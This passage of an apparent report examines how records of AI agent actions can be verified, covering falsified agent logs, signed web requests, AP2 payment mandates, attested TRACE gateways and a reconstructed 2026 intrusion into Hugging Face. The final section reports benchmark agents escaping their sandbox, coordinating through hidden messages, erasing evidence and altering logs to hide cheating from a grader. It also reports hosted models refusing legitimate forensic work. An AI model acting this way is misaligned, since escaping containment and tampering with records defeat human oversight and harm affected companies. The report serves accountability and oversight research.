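The agents repaired the fault in 12 of the 14 runs despite the false results. In the other two, the record contained a false claim of success. Given only the record and the benchmark's two files, Claude correctly reported both faults as unfixed. When it also had the ledger, it wrongly reported both as fixed. DeepSeek was wrong both times, with or without the ledger. Two runs are too few to estimate a rate, but they illustrate how outside evidence can mislead a reader, since the ledger proves only that the harness sent the model this test result.

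The ledger also helped readers less in the primary runs than Dai and colleagues had hoped. With it, the share of quotations that came from outside the harness rose by 12.4 percentage points for Claude and by 5.2 for each of the other two models. But the share that counted as corroborated, which they had chosen beforehand as the main measure, rose by 5.3 points for Claude and fell slightly for the others. Most of what readers quoted from the ledger was again the agent's own words. The mechanical comparison is a better use of the second record than giving it to a model and asking for a verdict.

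### Short coding tasks and an honest operator

All the evidence comes from five coding harnesses and fourteen tasks that took at most seven minutes per run. Agents that work for days produce longer records, and other harnesses would need new splitting rules and possibly new exemptions. The same team ran the agents, falsified the records and wrote the checks, but it registered its predictions beforehand and reports the failures. Of 59 predictions for the later experiments, 45 held as written.

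None of the tasks required a network connection, so the environment side only had to cover programs and files on the same machine. If an agent paid a supplier, such a log could show that a payment program had started and ended without an error, but not what the bank did. That information would have to come from records kept by the receiving service.

The end of a run is another weak point. The harness never sends the final tool output to the model, so the ledger contains only the exit code of the program that produced that output. One of the two alterations missed in the GPT-5.5 test changed "FAILED" to "PASSED" in such an output. An exit code can contradict a false test result, but it doesn't show the contents of a file or database that the agent read in its last step.

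Dai and colleagues also assume that the operator is honest. The harness can't change rows in the ledger, but the operator owns the database and can remove that protection or empty the table. The operator could then rewrite the ledger to match a false record, and both checks would pass.

The model provider has its own copy of the model traffic, which the operator can't edit. For the 84 GPT-5.5 runs, Dai and colleagues retrieved OpenAI's copies of all 708 model calls. Each copy was identical to the ledger's, and the checks produced the same findings from either source. These copies can expose an operator who rewrites the model traffic in the ledger, but not one who rewrites the ledger's log of programs and files. They also don't help against a harness that gives the model false information.

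The provider doesn't always have a copy, either. According to OpenAI's *Get chat completion*, the service returns a call only if the request asked for it to be stored. Documentation for a third-party client, MetaCPAN's *OpenAPI::Client::OpenAI::Path::chat completions completion id*, lists a command for deleting stored calls. An operator who wanted no outside copy could therefore turn storage off or delete the copies later. A missing copy wouldn't prove that the operator did either, because OpenAI returned only 426 of the 584 calls from the later cline and opencode runs, in which nobody was trying to hide anything.

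## Signed web requests and signed payment mandates

The second writer in the Hearsay experiments covered programs and files on a single machine. When an agent visits a website or pays a shop, the organisation at the other end also sees what the agent does. Web Bot Auth gives websites signed requests from the agent, and Google's Agent Payments Protocol gives shops the signed permission behind a purchase. The organisation can keep these as evidence.

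### One signed request from ChatGPT

Websites usually recognise automated visitors by their network address or by the User-Agent, a line of text that a program sends to identify itself. Anyone can copy that line. Panero complained in the slides *OpenAI Use Case* that lists of addresses change too often to be reliable.

*HTTP Message Signatures* (RFC 9421; Backman, Richer and Sporny, 2024) specifies how to sign selected parts of a web request. The sender selects the parts because proxies may have good reason to change the others. But a site also needs the sender's public key to check the signature, and Panero pointed out that setting up keys by hand doesn't work for large numbers of sites. Web Bot Auth, specified in *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (Meunier and Major, 2026), solves this by putting the address of the sender's key list in the request.

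*ChatGPT agent's user-agent* (Willison, 2025) includes a signed web request. Willison asked OpenAI's browsing agent to open a test page on his site and logged what it sent.

| Part of the request | Value | Signed |
|---|---|---|
| Site | simonwillison.net | Yes |
| Method | GET (fetch a page) | Yes |
| Path | /test-url-context | Yes |
| Where to find the keys | chatgpt.com | Yes |
| Time of signing | 4 August 2025, 20:53:58 UTC | Yes |
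| Expiry | One hour later | Yes |
| Nonce | A long random value for this request | Yes |
| Key identifier | otMqcjr17m… | Yes |
| User-Agent | Chrome on a Mac | No |

A site checks the request in four steps.

1. It fetches the key list from a fixed location on chatgpt.com, or uses a recent copy.
2. It picks the key that matches the identifier.
3. It rebuilds the signed text from the request it received and checks the signature.
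4. It checks the expiry time and, if it keeps a list of nonces, that it hasn't seen this one before.

If everything matches, someone with a key published on chatgpt.com signed the request. Meunier and Major stress that a match doesn't show whether the agent is harmless or whether anyone authorised the request.

Someone who copies a signed request can replay it, meaning send it again. A copy of Willison's request would have worked for an hour, and only for the same method and path on his site. Meunier and Major recommend an expiry of at most 24 hours, but the only things they require the signature to cover are the site and the location of the keys. A signature that covered only those would be valid for any page or form on the site until it expired. A nonce prevents replays only if the site stores the nonces it has seen and rejects duplicates, which the draft leaves to each site.

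The unsigned parts also matter if the site later uses the request as evidence. The signature on Willison's request would not have covered a query string (the parameters after a question mark in a web address), though the request had none. If an agent leaked confidential text in a query string, the signature would not prove it. The site could also add a fake leak to its own log, and the signature would still be valid.

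The same applies to the body of a request, which usually carries a form or payment order. An agent can protect the body by adding a hash of it and signing the hash. Meunier and Major make this optional because most automated requests only fetch pages, and an agent would have to hold the whole body in memory before sending it. A bank that wants to prove that an agent ordered a payment of €4,000 should require the signed hash.

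*Computer Science Conferences Should Require Nonrepudiable Experimental Results* (2026) requires a record of an agent's action to bind together the agent's identity, the action's inputs and outputs, and its place in the session, so that nobody can later deny any of them or alter them undetected. A minimal Web Bot Auth signature covers only the identity.

### Who signs requests and who checks them

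*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026) covered 30 agents and found that only one, ChatGPT agent, signed its requests. Six explicitly imitated ordinary Chrome traffic.

Adoption has grown since then, and OpenAI now signs requests from the cloud browser in ChatGPT Work. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Work's Cloud browser allowlisting*, the security and hosting companies Akamai, Cloudflare, HUMAN and Vercel automatically check these signatures for the sites they serve. At launch, the browser could not sign in to websites or complete payments, so its signed requests didn't include the actions most likely to cause a dispute.

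On 4 May, Google (2026) published *Authenticate requests with Web Bot Auth (experimental)*, which explains how to check its agents' signatures. Google signs only some of the requests from its Google-Agent and advises sites to keep checking network addresses as well. CHEQ, which sells protection against bots, reports that Shopify and Amazon's browser for agents have also adopted the protocol.

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes internet standards, is still working on Web Bot Auth. Its working group adopted the draft as an official document on 1 September 2026. The draft, which is meant to become a standard, expires on 5 March 2027 unless the group updates it.

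Signing is voluntary, and *FP-Agent* (2026) notes that this makes it ineffective against browsing agents that don't identify themselves. A site can't treat every unsigned request as suspicious, because people's browsers don't sign theirs either.

### One purchase with signed mandates

Buying something involves more parties than visiting a page, and each of them needs to know what the user allowed. Google's protocol, AP2, records this in mandates, which are signed permissions to buy and to pay. Suppose a user tells a shopping agent to buy running shoes for at most €120 by Friday, and then goes to bed. Under AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, the purchase works like this:

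1. The agent drafts two open mandates, one limiting what it may buy and the other what it may pay. A "trusted surface", a screen that runs on ordinary code without a language model, shows them to the user, who signs them. Both contain the agent's public key, so another agent can't use them.
2. The agent finds a pair for €110. The shop signs the checkout, which lists the shoes and the price.
3. The agent signs two closed mandates, one for the purchase and one for the payment. Both contain a hash of the shop's signed checkout.
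4. The credential provider, for example the user's digital wallet, compares the payment mandate with the user's limits and releases a payment credential.
5. The shop compares the purchase mandate with its own checkout and the user's limits. It then asks its payment processor to charge the user, and the processor checks that the credential is for this checkout.
6. The shop sends the agent a receipt for the order. The processor sends a signed payment receipt to the agent and the credential provider. Each receipt refers to its mandate by hash.

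If the user is still awake, they can look at the €110 checkout and sign the closed mandates themselves, which makes the open ones unnecessary.

According to Eco, a payment mandate can specify a budget, permitted payees, a date range and how often the agent may repeat the payment. The agent shows each party only the limits that party needs to check.

The payment mandate identifies the basket by its hash, so it doesn't reveal the items to the wallet. AP2 bans signature methods that always produce the same signature for the same checkout. Otherwise, somebody could collect signed checkouts for likely baskets, hash them and look for a match with the hash in the mandate.

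### How a dispute would go

In a dispute, someone collects the mandates and receipts, rechecks the signatures and limits, recomputes the hash of the checkout, and checks that each receipt matches its mandate. These documents would help more with some complaints about the shoes than with others.

| The user's complaint | What the signed documents establish |
|---|---|
| "I was charged €150" | The user's limit was €120, so the wallet and the shop should have refused |
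| "The agent bought the wrong size" | A breach, but only if the mandate specified a size |
| "I never gave this permission" | Somebody signed it with the user's key, or the agent's provider vouched for it |
| "The shoes never arrived" | The shop accepted the order |

AP2 doesn't determine who bears the loss. It explicitly leaves out how to resolve disputes and how long anyone must keep the documents, so those decisions remain with the card network, the bank or a court.

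The complaint about permission is the hardest to settle. AP2 accepts a signature from an approved agent provider in place of the user's own. If the user then has a dispute with that provider, the evidence of consent is the provider's own statement. AP2 also allows one company to play several or all roles, so the signatures of the agent, the trusted surface and the wallet could all come from the same company. They would then be much weaker evidence than signatures from three independent companies.

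Another weakness is that an agent could try to use one permission twice. AP2 forbids an agent to present another open mandate until it has received a rejection for the previous one. But this rule relies on the agent to comply, even though AP2 treats agents as potential attackers. A shop can't see what the agent has bought elsewhere. The user's wallet could detect the second purchase if both payments go through it.

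### Card networks and adoption

Visa and Mastercard have their own schemes for parts of the same process. Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol builds on HTTP Message Signatures and helps a shop recognise an approved agent before it buys anything. Mastercard's Agent Pay gives a registered agent a token to use instead of the card number. AP2 focuses more on recording what the user agreed to.

When Google launched AP2, it said that more than 60 firms supported the protocol, including Mastercard, American Express and PayPal, according to PYMNTS's *Google Unveils a Payment Protocol for AI-Driven Commerce*. Their support doesn't mean that they process payments with it. On its developer blog, PayPal describes possible uses of mandates, such as passing them to card issuers and using them in fraud checks.

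### Request, receipt and effect

In the misdirected payment, a signed request would prove that somebody with the agent's key asked the bank to pay €4,000. A signed receipt from the bank would prove that the bank claimed to have accepted the order. Neither document would prove the effect, which is that the money leaves the company's account and reaches the forger's.

Even an accurate receipt can give the wrong impression of a request's effect. If Railway had signed one when it accepted the request to delete PocketOS's database, the receipt would have recorded a success, although Railway later restored the database.

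What a receipt can show also depends on who signed it. A program that runs alongside the agent signs the receipts in Sahu (2026), in *Signed, Hash-Chained Action Receipts for AI Agents*, and the harness signs them in *Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs*. These receipts show what the agent's side recorded about the call. A receipt is independent evidence of what happened at the other end only if the receiving service signed it, as in AP2 or *Notarized Agents*.

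The service in *Notarized Agents* takes the owner's encryption key from the signed token that authorises the agent, so a compromised agent can't substitute a different key. The receipt contains the type of action, the result, the time, and hashes of the input and output. If the agent's log misstates what it sent, the log won't match the hash, but the owner can't recover the original text from the hash.

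Creating a receipt took about 0.45 milliseconds on a laptop, and each one takes up 467 bytes, so processing time and storage are not obstacles to adoption. The paper puts adoption in 2026 at zero and acknowledges that services currently have no reason to issue receipts. Payments may be the best place to start, because shops and payment processors already need proof of what they agreed to.

The table compares what each kind of evidence is worth when something goes wrong.

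| Problem | Signed request | Receipt signed by the service | The effect itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| Somebody steals the signing key | The thief's requests look like the agent's | The thief can issue receipts for actions that never happened | A forged document doesn't move money or change data |
| The agent uses a person's account | Reveals the agent's software, if it signs | Names the account, and the agent only if the service identified it | Looks the same whoever caused it |
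| The service keeps no record | The agent's copy doesn't prove that the request arrived | Exists only if the service issued one and somebody else kept it | Has to be found in the changed system |

The damage from a stolen key depends on how quickly others stop accepting it. Web Bot Auth has no way to revoke a key. The agent's operator can only remove it from the published list and wait for sites to fetch the list again. The sample list in the draft allows sites to keep a copy for 24 hours. If a site fetched it at 9:00 and the operator removed the key at 10:00, the thief could keep using the key there until 9:00 the next day.

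Key revocation in *Notarized Agents* depends on when the public log added a receipt, because a thief could put any time into the receipt itself. Suppose somebody steals a bank's key at noon and the bank revokes it from 15:00. Receipts logged before noon remain good evidence, and the owner rejects those logged from 15:00 onwards. Receipts logged in between still pass the checks, and the owner can't tell which are genuine. In AP2, a thief with only the agent's key can't exceed the limits the user signed, and AP2 recommends that open mandates expire as soon as the task allows.

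Shared access made it hard to identify the sender in both the PocketOS deletion and the invented firm's fourth email. A request signature would help if the agent used one, but an unsigned request would again appear to come from the account's owner.

A signature doesn't prove that a language model chose the action. *Proof-of-Agentness* (2026) points out that an ordinary script can use an agent's authenticated identity. Cloudflare's *Bot Information for ChatGPT agent* classifies the agent as controllable by end users, so a signed request may follow a person's instructions exactly.

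Missing records are a problem even when every key is safe. If an owner finds no receipts in the log, the agent may have done nothing, or it may have used services that don't issue any. *Notarized Agents* calls this a suppression attack and doesn't solve it. A service could also collude with the operator and sign a false receipt. The suggested defence is to compare receipts from several services involved in the same action. AP2 makes such comparisons easier because the agent, the wallet, the card network and the processor may all have copies of the payment documents, so if one loses its copy, another may still have one.

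### The privacy cost of signed reads

Much of what an agent does on the web is reading, and what a person reads can reveal a lot about them. Suppose someone sends ChatGPT's agent to a clinic's website and then to a debt adviser's. ChatGPT's signature identifies the visitor to both sites only as ChatGPT. If the person's agent had its own key, the two sites could compare logs and link the visits. A company that checks signatures for both sites could link the visits without asking either site.

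Meunier and Major therefore advise against keys that belong to one human and against long-lived unique identifiers. But they also recommend that every automated client have its own key pair, so that sites can attribute its requests, and the signer in one of their examples is agent.alice.example. These recommendations are hard to reconcile. A key shared by all of a provider's customers protects their privacy, but a site with a complaint can't tell whose agent was responsible. It would have to ask the provider to check its logs, and signed requests were supposed to make such records less important.

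Receipts raise the same problem. *Actions with Receipts* (2026) warns that receipt logs can retain sensitive content or identifiers that link records together, and calls for restricting access, recording less data and limiting how long operators keep it. *Notarized Agents* encrypts the contents, but each entry in its public log shows which service signed it and a hash of the agent's token, so anyone could see that one token had been used at both the clinic and the debt adviser. An owner could avoid this by issuing a new token for each task, but would then have to keep all the tokens to find the receipts again. Destroying the owner's private key would make old receipts unreadable, but the list of services the agent had used would stay public.

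## TRACE and records written inside attested hardware

A signature on an entry or a receipt shows which key signed it, but not which program used the key or whether the recorder was running the whole time. In the misdirected payment, the operator owned the gateway and its key. It could have run a modified gateway that left out awkward actions, or switched the gateway off for an hour and later signed an invented account of that hour, and the signatures would still have been valid.

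AgenTrust's *cMCP (Confidential MCP)* (2026) documents an open-source gateway for agents that reach their tools through the widely used Model Context Protocol (MCP). It describes two more weaknesses of gateways that run as ordinary software. An administrator can replace an approved policy file with another, and malicious code in the policy checker can turn a refusal into a permission. cMCP can instead run in a part of the processor that the operator can't reach, and the processor signs a statement about the software running there.

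The gateway writes its records in a format called TRACE (Trust, Runtime Attestation and Compliance Evidence). OPAQUE, which sells confidential computing (the use of such protected hardware), led the work on TRACE. In August 2026 the company contributed the specification to the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that hosts open-source projects.

### Measuring a program and signing the result

Whoever controls an ordinary machine can read and change the memory of any program on it. A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a protected area of a processor designed to prevent this. Its code and data stay encrypted in memory, out of reach of the operating system and the machine's administrator. AMD's version is SEV-SNP and Intel's is TDX.

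The operator still chooses what to load into the TEE, so an outsider needs to know what was loaded. Attestation provides this information in four steps.

1. The processor hashes the software as it loads it. This hash is the measurement, and changing one byte of the software changes it.
2. The gateway creates a signing key inside the TEE, and the private half never leaves.
3. The processor signs a report, called a quote, with a key that the chip maker has certified. The quote contains the measurement and a short value from the gateway, which can cover its public key and settings.
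4. A verifier checks the quote's signature against the chip maker's published keys and compares the measurement with that of the build it expects.

If everything matches, the expected program holds the signing key. The operator can't re-sign a rewritten ledger without that key, and loading a modified gateway changes the measurement. A TEE should also protect the recorder from an intruder who takes over the host. Bindschaedler and colleagues can't vouch for entries their Flight Recorder writes after such a takeover.

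The measurement doesn't identify the source code that produced it, so somebody has to establish that link before comparing the measurement with an expected build. An auditor could build the gateway from its public code and check whether the measurement matches, or could rely on a signed statement from the service that built it. *Verifiable Evidence at the MCP Boundary* (Siddique, 2026) lists such build statements for cMCP as future work. Siddique is OPAQUE's chief platform officer and leads the TRACE project.

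The verifier also has to know what the measurement covers. When cMCP starts, it hashes its own code, policy files and settings, and on AMD and Intel hardware the processor includes the result in the quote. But a modified gateway could submit the genuine gateway's hash instead of its own, so the processor's own measurement has to cover the gateway as well as the system underneath it.

A quote describes the software at the moment of measurement. cMCP obtains a new one whenever it reloads its policy, and by default it treats a quote as fresh for 24 hours. If an attacker exploits a bug in the gateway an hour after it starts, the measurement does not change. MITRE, an American non-profit research organisation, therefore separates evidence about the platform and the software image from evidence about how the software behaves while it runs in its draft *Framework for Continuous Remote Attestation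 in Confidential Computing Environments* (2026). It considers attestation at launch well established but writes that "continuous attestation at runtime remains largely undefined".

### What a TRACE record contains

AgenTrust's *TRACE* (2026), the project's page for version 0.1 of the specification, includes a sample record for an agent that processes payments.

| Part of the record | Value in the sample | Standard it uses |
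|---|---|---|
| Agent | payments-processor | SPIFFE, for the identities of running programs |
| Model | Claude Sonnet 4.6, with a hash of its weights | SPDX or CycloneDX, for lists of components |
| Hardware | AMD SEV-SNP, with a measurement | RFC 9711, for attestation claims |
| Policy | Hash of the rules, version 1.2.0, "enforce" | Added by TRACE |
| Data class | Confidential | Added by TRACE |
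| Tool calls | Three calls, with a hash of the transcript | MCP or A2A, for messages to tools and other agents |
| Build | Builder's address and a hash | SLSA, for how a program was built |
| Verdict | "Affirming", with the verifier's address | EAR, for verifiers' results |
| Anchor | Address in a public registry | SCITT, for append-only registries |

All of this goes into a single signed token in RFC 9711 format, together with the public key for checking the signature. SCITT (Supply Chain Integrity, Transparency and Trust) is the IETF's work on public registries of signed statements.

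AgenTrust says that a reader can verify each field independently, but this is doubtful for the sample's model field. A company that uses Claude through Anthropic's service doesn't have the weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, so its gateway can't hash them and could only copy a hash from somebody else. The gateway can record which model was reported to it, but the quote for the gateway doesn't prove that this model answered.

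The list of tool calls is brief to protect privacy. In cMCP's version, each item gives the tool's name, the data class and the policy decision. For the misdirected payment, a reader would see four permitted calls: one to the mailbox, one to the database and two to the bank. The list wouldn't show that the agent had changed the supplier's account to the one ending 7731. An investigator would have to get the gateway's full log from the operator and look for the account number there. A hash ties the list to that log.

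The policy field proves which rules the gateway loaded, but those rules may still be bad. Microsoft gives an example in the documentation for its Agent Governance Toolkit, which Siddique created. If the rules allow an agent to read a database and send Slack messages, the agent can post the customer list to a public channel without breaking either rule. A reader also needs to check which mode cMCP was in. In advisory mode, it logs a forbidden call but lets it through, and in silent mode, it evaluates the rules but neither logs nor blocks anything.

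### Who checks a record and where it is anchored

TRACE takes its division of roles from the IETF's *RATS Arch & Terms* (RFC 9334, 2023). The attester is the machine that produces the evidence. The verifier appraises the evidence, and the relying party, such as the supplier or the bank, uses that appraisal to decide whether to trust the machine.

The relying party can do the verifier's work itself. cMCP comes with a program that checks a record offline, including its signature, its age, the policy hash and the consistency of the log's hash chain. But the supplier would first need to know the correct policy hash and measurement, and few suppliers will want to keep track of those. Siddique expects that commercial authorities may do this for them, much as certificate authorities do for websites. OPAQUE would be well placed to sell that service. Siddique concedes that relying on such authorities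 would bring back some of the concentration of power that an open format is supposed to avoid, and that a format tends to change to suit its largest implementer.

AgenTrust has a public registry for anchoring records, built as an append-only Merkle tree. In late July, though, Siddique said that anchoring each cMCP record in a transparency log was still in progress. Until that works, an operator can withhold a record without leaving a gap that outsiders could notice. The TEE protects the gateway's memory, but a finished record is an ordinary file that the operator can delete.

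By default, cMCP signs one record at the end of each session, but an operator can configure it to sign one per call. Under the default, an operator who cut the power halfway through a session might leave no signed record of the calls already made.

### What an attested gateway adds to completeness

Attestation makes it much harder for the operator to omit from the log a call that passed through the gateway. The genuine program adds every call to its hash chain, and a version that skipped some would have a different measurement. If an attested gateway had written the invented firm's agent log, the auditor investigating the unexplained fourth email could have largely ruled out a missing entry. The remaining explanations would be that the agent used another route or that a person sent the email.

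Attestation does not reveal when an agent bypasses the gateway, because the measurement, the quote and the record are the same as if the agent had done nothing. The proof by Zhao and colleagues therefore still applies. A gateway in a TEE would not have recorded the PocketOS agent's direct call to Railway unless the network had forced the call through it.

OPAQUE (2026) nevertheless uses an escape as an argument for TRACE. In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a security test. OPAQUE argues that written policies and sandbox settings don't prove which controls stayed in force. That is true, but OPAQUE also says the models had found an unexpected path out of their environment. A gateway on the expected path could have proved that it was running and still missed the attack.

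To close such routes, the operator has to block the agent's network access to everything except the gateway and keep all passwords and tokens where the agent can't find them. AgenTrust offers an experimental Linux sandbox that confines the agent, along with tests for ways around it. An outsider would also need evidence that the sandbox was active, because a quote for the gateway doesn't cover the machine the agent runs on.

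The receiving service could also require requests to come through the attested gateway, as browsers require certificates to be logged. If the bank accepted the agent's payment orders only when they were signed with a key tied to a valid attestation quote, every payment that went through would have passed through a recorder running a known build. This is the strongest form of completeness that an attested gateway could offer, but it would cover only services that required such signatures.

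A genuine gateway can also record a staged session. The operator could connect a script to it in place of the agent, have the script make a few harmless calls, and give the auditor that record instead of the real one. The quote would be valid because the right program wrote the record. The bank's statement would expose the trick by showing a payment that the record lacks.

The results of calls need outside confirmation for a similar reason. Siddique says a record currently covers only the gateway's side: the tools the agent called, the policy decision on each call and the policy that was loaded. The tool server runs outside the TEE, and the project plans to extend attestation to it later. If a faulty server reported a payment that never went through, an attested gateway would pass on the error unchanged.

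Finally, the reader has to trust the chip maker, whose keys and firmware underlie every quote. Research published in 2025 showed that people with physical access to fully patched AMD and Intel systems could defeat these protections. An operator that keeps the server in its own building has that access. Attestation is therefore more convincing when the gateway runs in the data centre of a cloud company with no stake in the dispute, although the reader then has to trust that company to guard its machines. According to *Linux Foundation Takes Stewardship of TRACE to Build Trust in AI Agents* (Mboizi, 2026), TRACE's documentation also excludes side-channel attacks, which infer secrets from signs such as timing.

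### Backing, testing and use

The Linux Foundation (2026) says that AMD, Intel, Microsoft, OPAQUE and the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi developed TRACE together. AMD and Intel make the processors it relies on, and Microsoft rents out machines that contain them. Their involvement makes the format more likely to work on common hardware, but all three have a commercial interest in companies deciding they need it.

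The foundation is supposed to keep the specification independent of any one vendor. It is less clear who will host the technical work. The foundation's statement named the Coalition for Secure AI, but Infosecurity Magazine (2026) was later told that the foundation and OPAQUE had removed all mentions of the coalition from their statements.

The project has tested its checking program on a genuine AMD report from Microsoft's cloud and a genuine Intel quote from Google's. Siddique says it hasn't yet tested the third option, a separate security chip called a TPM, in the same way. The AMD and Intel tests show that the program can read real quotes, but not that the gateway resists attack. No one appears to have published an independent evaluation of TRACE or cMCP.

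Evidence of production use is also missing. The Linux Foundation reports nearly 135,000 downloads in ten weeks, but automated build systems download packages repeatedly, so the figure is weak evidence of how many companies use TRACE. AgenTrust calls both the specification and the gateway developer previews. Its page for cMCP invites companies that run the gateway in production to add their names to a list, but names none. Anyone can also try cMCP on a laptop in a software mode, which produces signed records without hardware proof.

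### Which program ran, and what the model computed

When announcing TRACE, OPAQUE's chief executive, Aaron Fulkerson, said that people may not always be able to predict how models reason, but can "prove what they actually did". His first point is fair, since attestation doesn't let people predict how a model will reason. But the record proves less than he claims, because it covers calls at the gateway and not their effects.

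In cMCP, the attested program is the gateway, and the model runs elsewhere. Siddique lists as future work support for confidential graphics processors, which could run models. If that work were finished and the whole model ran inside a TEE with a known hash for its weights, attestation could show, in the case of the misdirected payment, that this exact model received the forged invoice and produced the request to change the supplier's account.

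But the hash only identifies a file of billions of numbers, not how those numbers turned an invoice into a database change. The measurement would be the same whether the model treated the new account number as a routine update or followed an instruction hidden in the invoice. An investigator with the same model and input could rerun the model with parts of the invoice removed to see which part mattered. The attested record would make that experiment more reliable by establishing which model and input to use, but the explanation would have to come from the experiment or from research into the model's internals.

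Mboizi reports that TRACE doesn't record a model's chain of thought, but *Verifiable Agent Conversation Records* (Birkholz, Heldt and Steele, 2026) proposes a signed format that includes reasoning traces. If the model and the recorder both ran in a TEE, a reader could be confident that the model had written the recorded reasoning, but it could still be a poor explanation of why the model changed the supplier's account.

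## The July 2026 Hugging Face intrusion, reconstructed from logs

The break-in that OPAQUE cites also tested how well investigators can reconstruct what AI agents did. They had to rely on ordinary logs from two companies and files recovered from a machine that neither company owned.

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing its models on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which AI agents find and exploit software vulnerabilities. According to its technical report on the incident, OpenAI had disabled some safeguards to measure the models' full abilities. It ran the models in a sandbox meant to keep them off the internet, but the agents got out through Artifactory, a program that supplied them with software packages. They then took over an application that a customer of the cloud company Modal had left open, and used it as a base for entering Hugging Face's systems. Hugging Face inferred that they were looking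 for the benchmark's solutions. Two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, examined the models' behaviour separately.

### Four and a half days, about half of them inside Hugging Face

Hugging Face published its reconstruction, *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026), on 27 July. In the summary, which Schneier (2026) quotes in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face*, the company counts about 17,600 actions in about 6,280 clusters, from 02:28 UTC on 9 July to 14:14 UTC on 13 July.

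The daily figures come from noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*.

| Day | Actions | Main activity |
|---|---|---|
| 9 July | 3,779 | Leaving the sandbox and setting up a base |
| 10 July | 1,135 | Looking for ways in |
| 11 July | 7,677 | Spreading through servers and the network |
| 12 July | 3,892 | Reaching the internal network and source code |
| 13 July | 1,130 | Copying data out, keeping access and cleaning up |

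The whole campaign lasted about four and a half days, but the agents were inside Hugging Face for only "roughly two and a half days", according to a company passage quoted in Tildes' *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*. OpenAI's list of events fits this. The agents first obtained internal information from a Hugging Face server at 04:38 UTC on 11 July, about 58 hours before the last recovered action. They first ran a command of their own on one of its servers that afternoon. More than a quarter of the 17,600 actions had therefore happened before the agents got in.

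OpenAI found that agents had run code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face says the only customer content the agents accessed was five datasets whose names and files suggest a link to the benchmark or to CyberGym, a related one.

### Which logs survived

The most useful evidence came from the machine at Modal, where Hugging Face retrieved some of the agents' logs while it was stopping the attack. It matched these logs to commands and then to records from its own servers and public interface, which gave it records of many actions from both the agents' side and its own.

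Nobody can say what share of the agents' actions Hugging Face recovered. On 16 July, Hugging Face said in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) that it had analysed the "full attacker action log" of more than 17,000 events. Eleven days later it wrote of "some of the agent logs" and of actions it had been "able to recover". The later wording is more credible, because the agents had full control of the Modal machine and could have deleted anything on it.

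The agents had also encrypted many of the commands and files they sent, and Hugging Face deciphered most of them. For the rest, investigators know that the agents sent something but not what it was.

Several signs suggest that the agents removed or disguised evidence. The July disclosure refers to separating "genuine impact from decoy activity", though it gives no example of a decoy. *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (Willison, 2026) describes the agent as cleaning up after itself at the end. It also quotes a command that used the option `--no-logs-no-support` to start a private network connection. None of this proves that the agents meant to deceive investigators, since human attackers' scripts often contain the same steps and a model could have copied them.

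OpenAI has better evidence of deliberate tampering, because it could read its models' reasoning. It found that the models sometimes tried to erase or alter their own outputs and message logs to hide their cheating from the benchmark's automatic grader. OpenAI says that none of the attempts it observed changed the logs its graders and monitors saw, and that there was little evidence of attempts to mislead human reviewers. These findings are only partly reassuring, because a search for tampering is least likely to find the attempts that succeeded.

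It is also unclear whether OpenAI kept a record of the messages that agents left one another in Artifactory. The agents had been leaving these messages since May, and their activity caused Artifactory to crash on 4 July. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), a summary of a talk OpenAI gave at the Black Hat security conference, reports that OpenAI deleted the messages after the crash. OpenAI says in its technical report that it took Artifactory offline and preserved its storage. These accounts can both be true if OpenAI kept a copy before clearing the live system.

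Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI asked the independent reviewers, METR and Redwood, to look only at events between 7 and 13 July. The public depends mainly on OpenAI and the advisers it hired, including the security company CrowdStrike, for information about the weeks of messages before that and the attack on OpenAI's own systems on 19 July.

### Reading 17,000 events with a local model

An analyst who spent one minute on each of the 17,600 actions would need 293 hours, or more than seven working weeks, to review the log. Hugging Face, which had noticed the intrusion by using language models to sort security alerts, also used them to read the log. It used them to work out the order of events, list the passwords and access tokens the agents had touched, and look for the actions that had done real damage. The company says this took hours instead of the usual days.

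Hugging Face first tried models hosted by commercial providers, but their safeguards blocked requests containing real attack commands because they couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Tom's Hardware identifies the blocked models as Anthropic's Fable 5 and an earlier Opus model. Hugging Face switched to GLM-5.2, a model from the Beijing company Z.ai that anyone can download and run. It ran the model on its own servers, which also kept the credentials in the logs within the company.

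Hugging Face now advises others to choose and test such a model before they need it. This is sensible for anyone who expects to audit agents, because a hosted model is most likely to refuse to analyze the very records that are most useful after an attack.

The speed of the reading isn't evidence of its accuracy. In the Hearsay experiments, models left out most of an agent's relevant actions but rarely invented any. If GLM-5.2 made similar mistakes, the timeline is more likely to omit real events than to include false ones. Matching the agents' logs with Hugging Face's own reduced this risk, but it couldn't recover actions missing from both.

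OpenAI has used automated reading on a larger scale, searching the reasoning, actions and outputs from millions of past runs for similar behaviour. It also says its current monitoring system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. But OpenAI improved that monitoring after studying this attack, so it should do well on it. Its performance on an incident its designers hadn't seen would be better evidence.

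### From an unknown attacker to OpenAI

OpenAI had recorded warning signs before the intrusion. On 26 May, a team saw an agent using the messages in Artifactory and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June, responders traced an alert to ExploitGym, but the staff on call advised that the test did not need to be stopped. On 5 July, after the crash, responders found an administrator account that an agent had created. They repaired Artifactory, and the security tests resumed on 7 July. According to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for detecting incidents did not yet understand the significance of the messages.

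**16 July.** Hugging Face announced that an autonomous AI system had broken in over the previous weekend. The company didn't know which model was behind the attack, or whether it was a commercial model with its safeguards bypassed or one the attacker had downloaded. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* notes that Hugging Face had also reported the intrusion to law enforcement.

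On **17 July**, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face, but only as a customer that wanted to know whether its own data was safe. Willison's summary of the Black Hat talk dates this to 16 July.

**19 July.** At 12:03 UTC, a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to unusual activity by accounts connected to Artifactory. Responders traced it to another ExploitGym run and began stopping the tests at 17:37. They had no reason yet to connect the activity with Hugging Face, and it wasn't part of the attack there.

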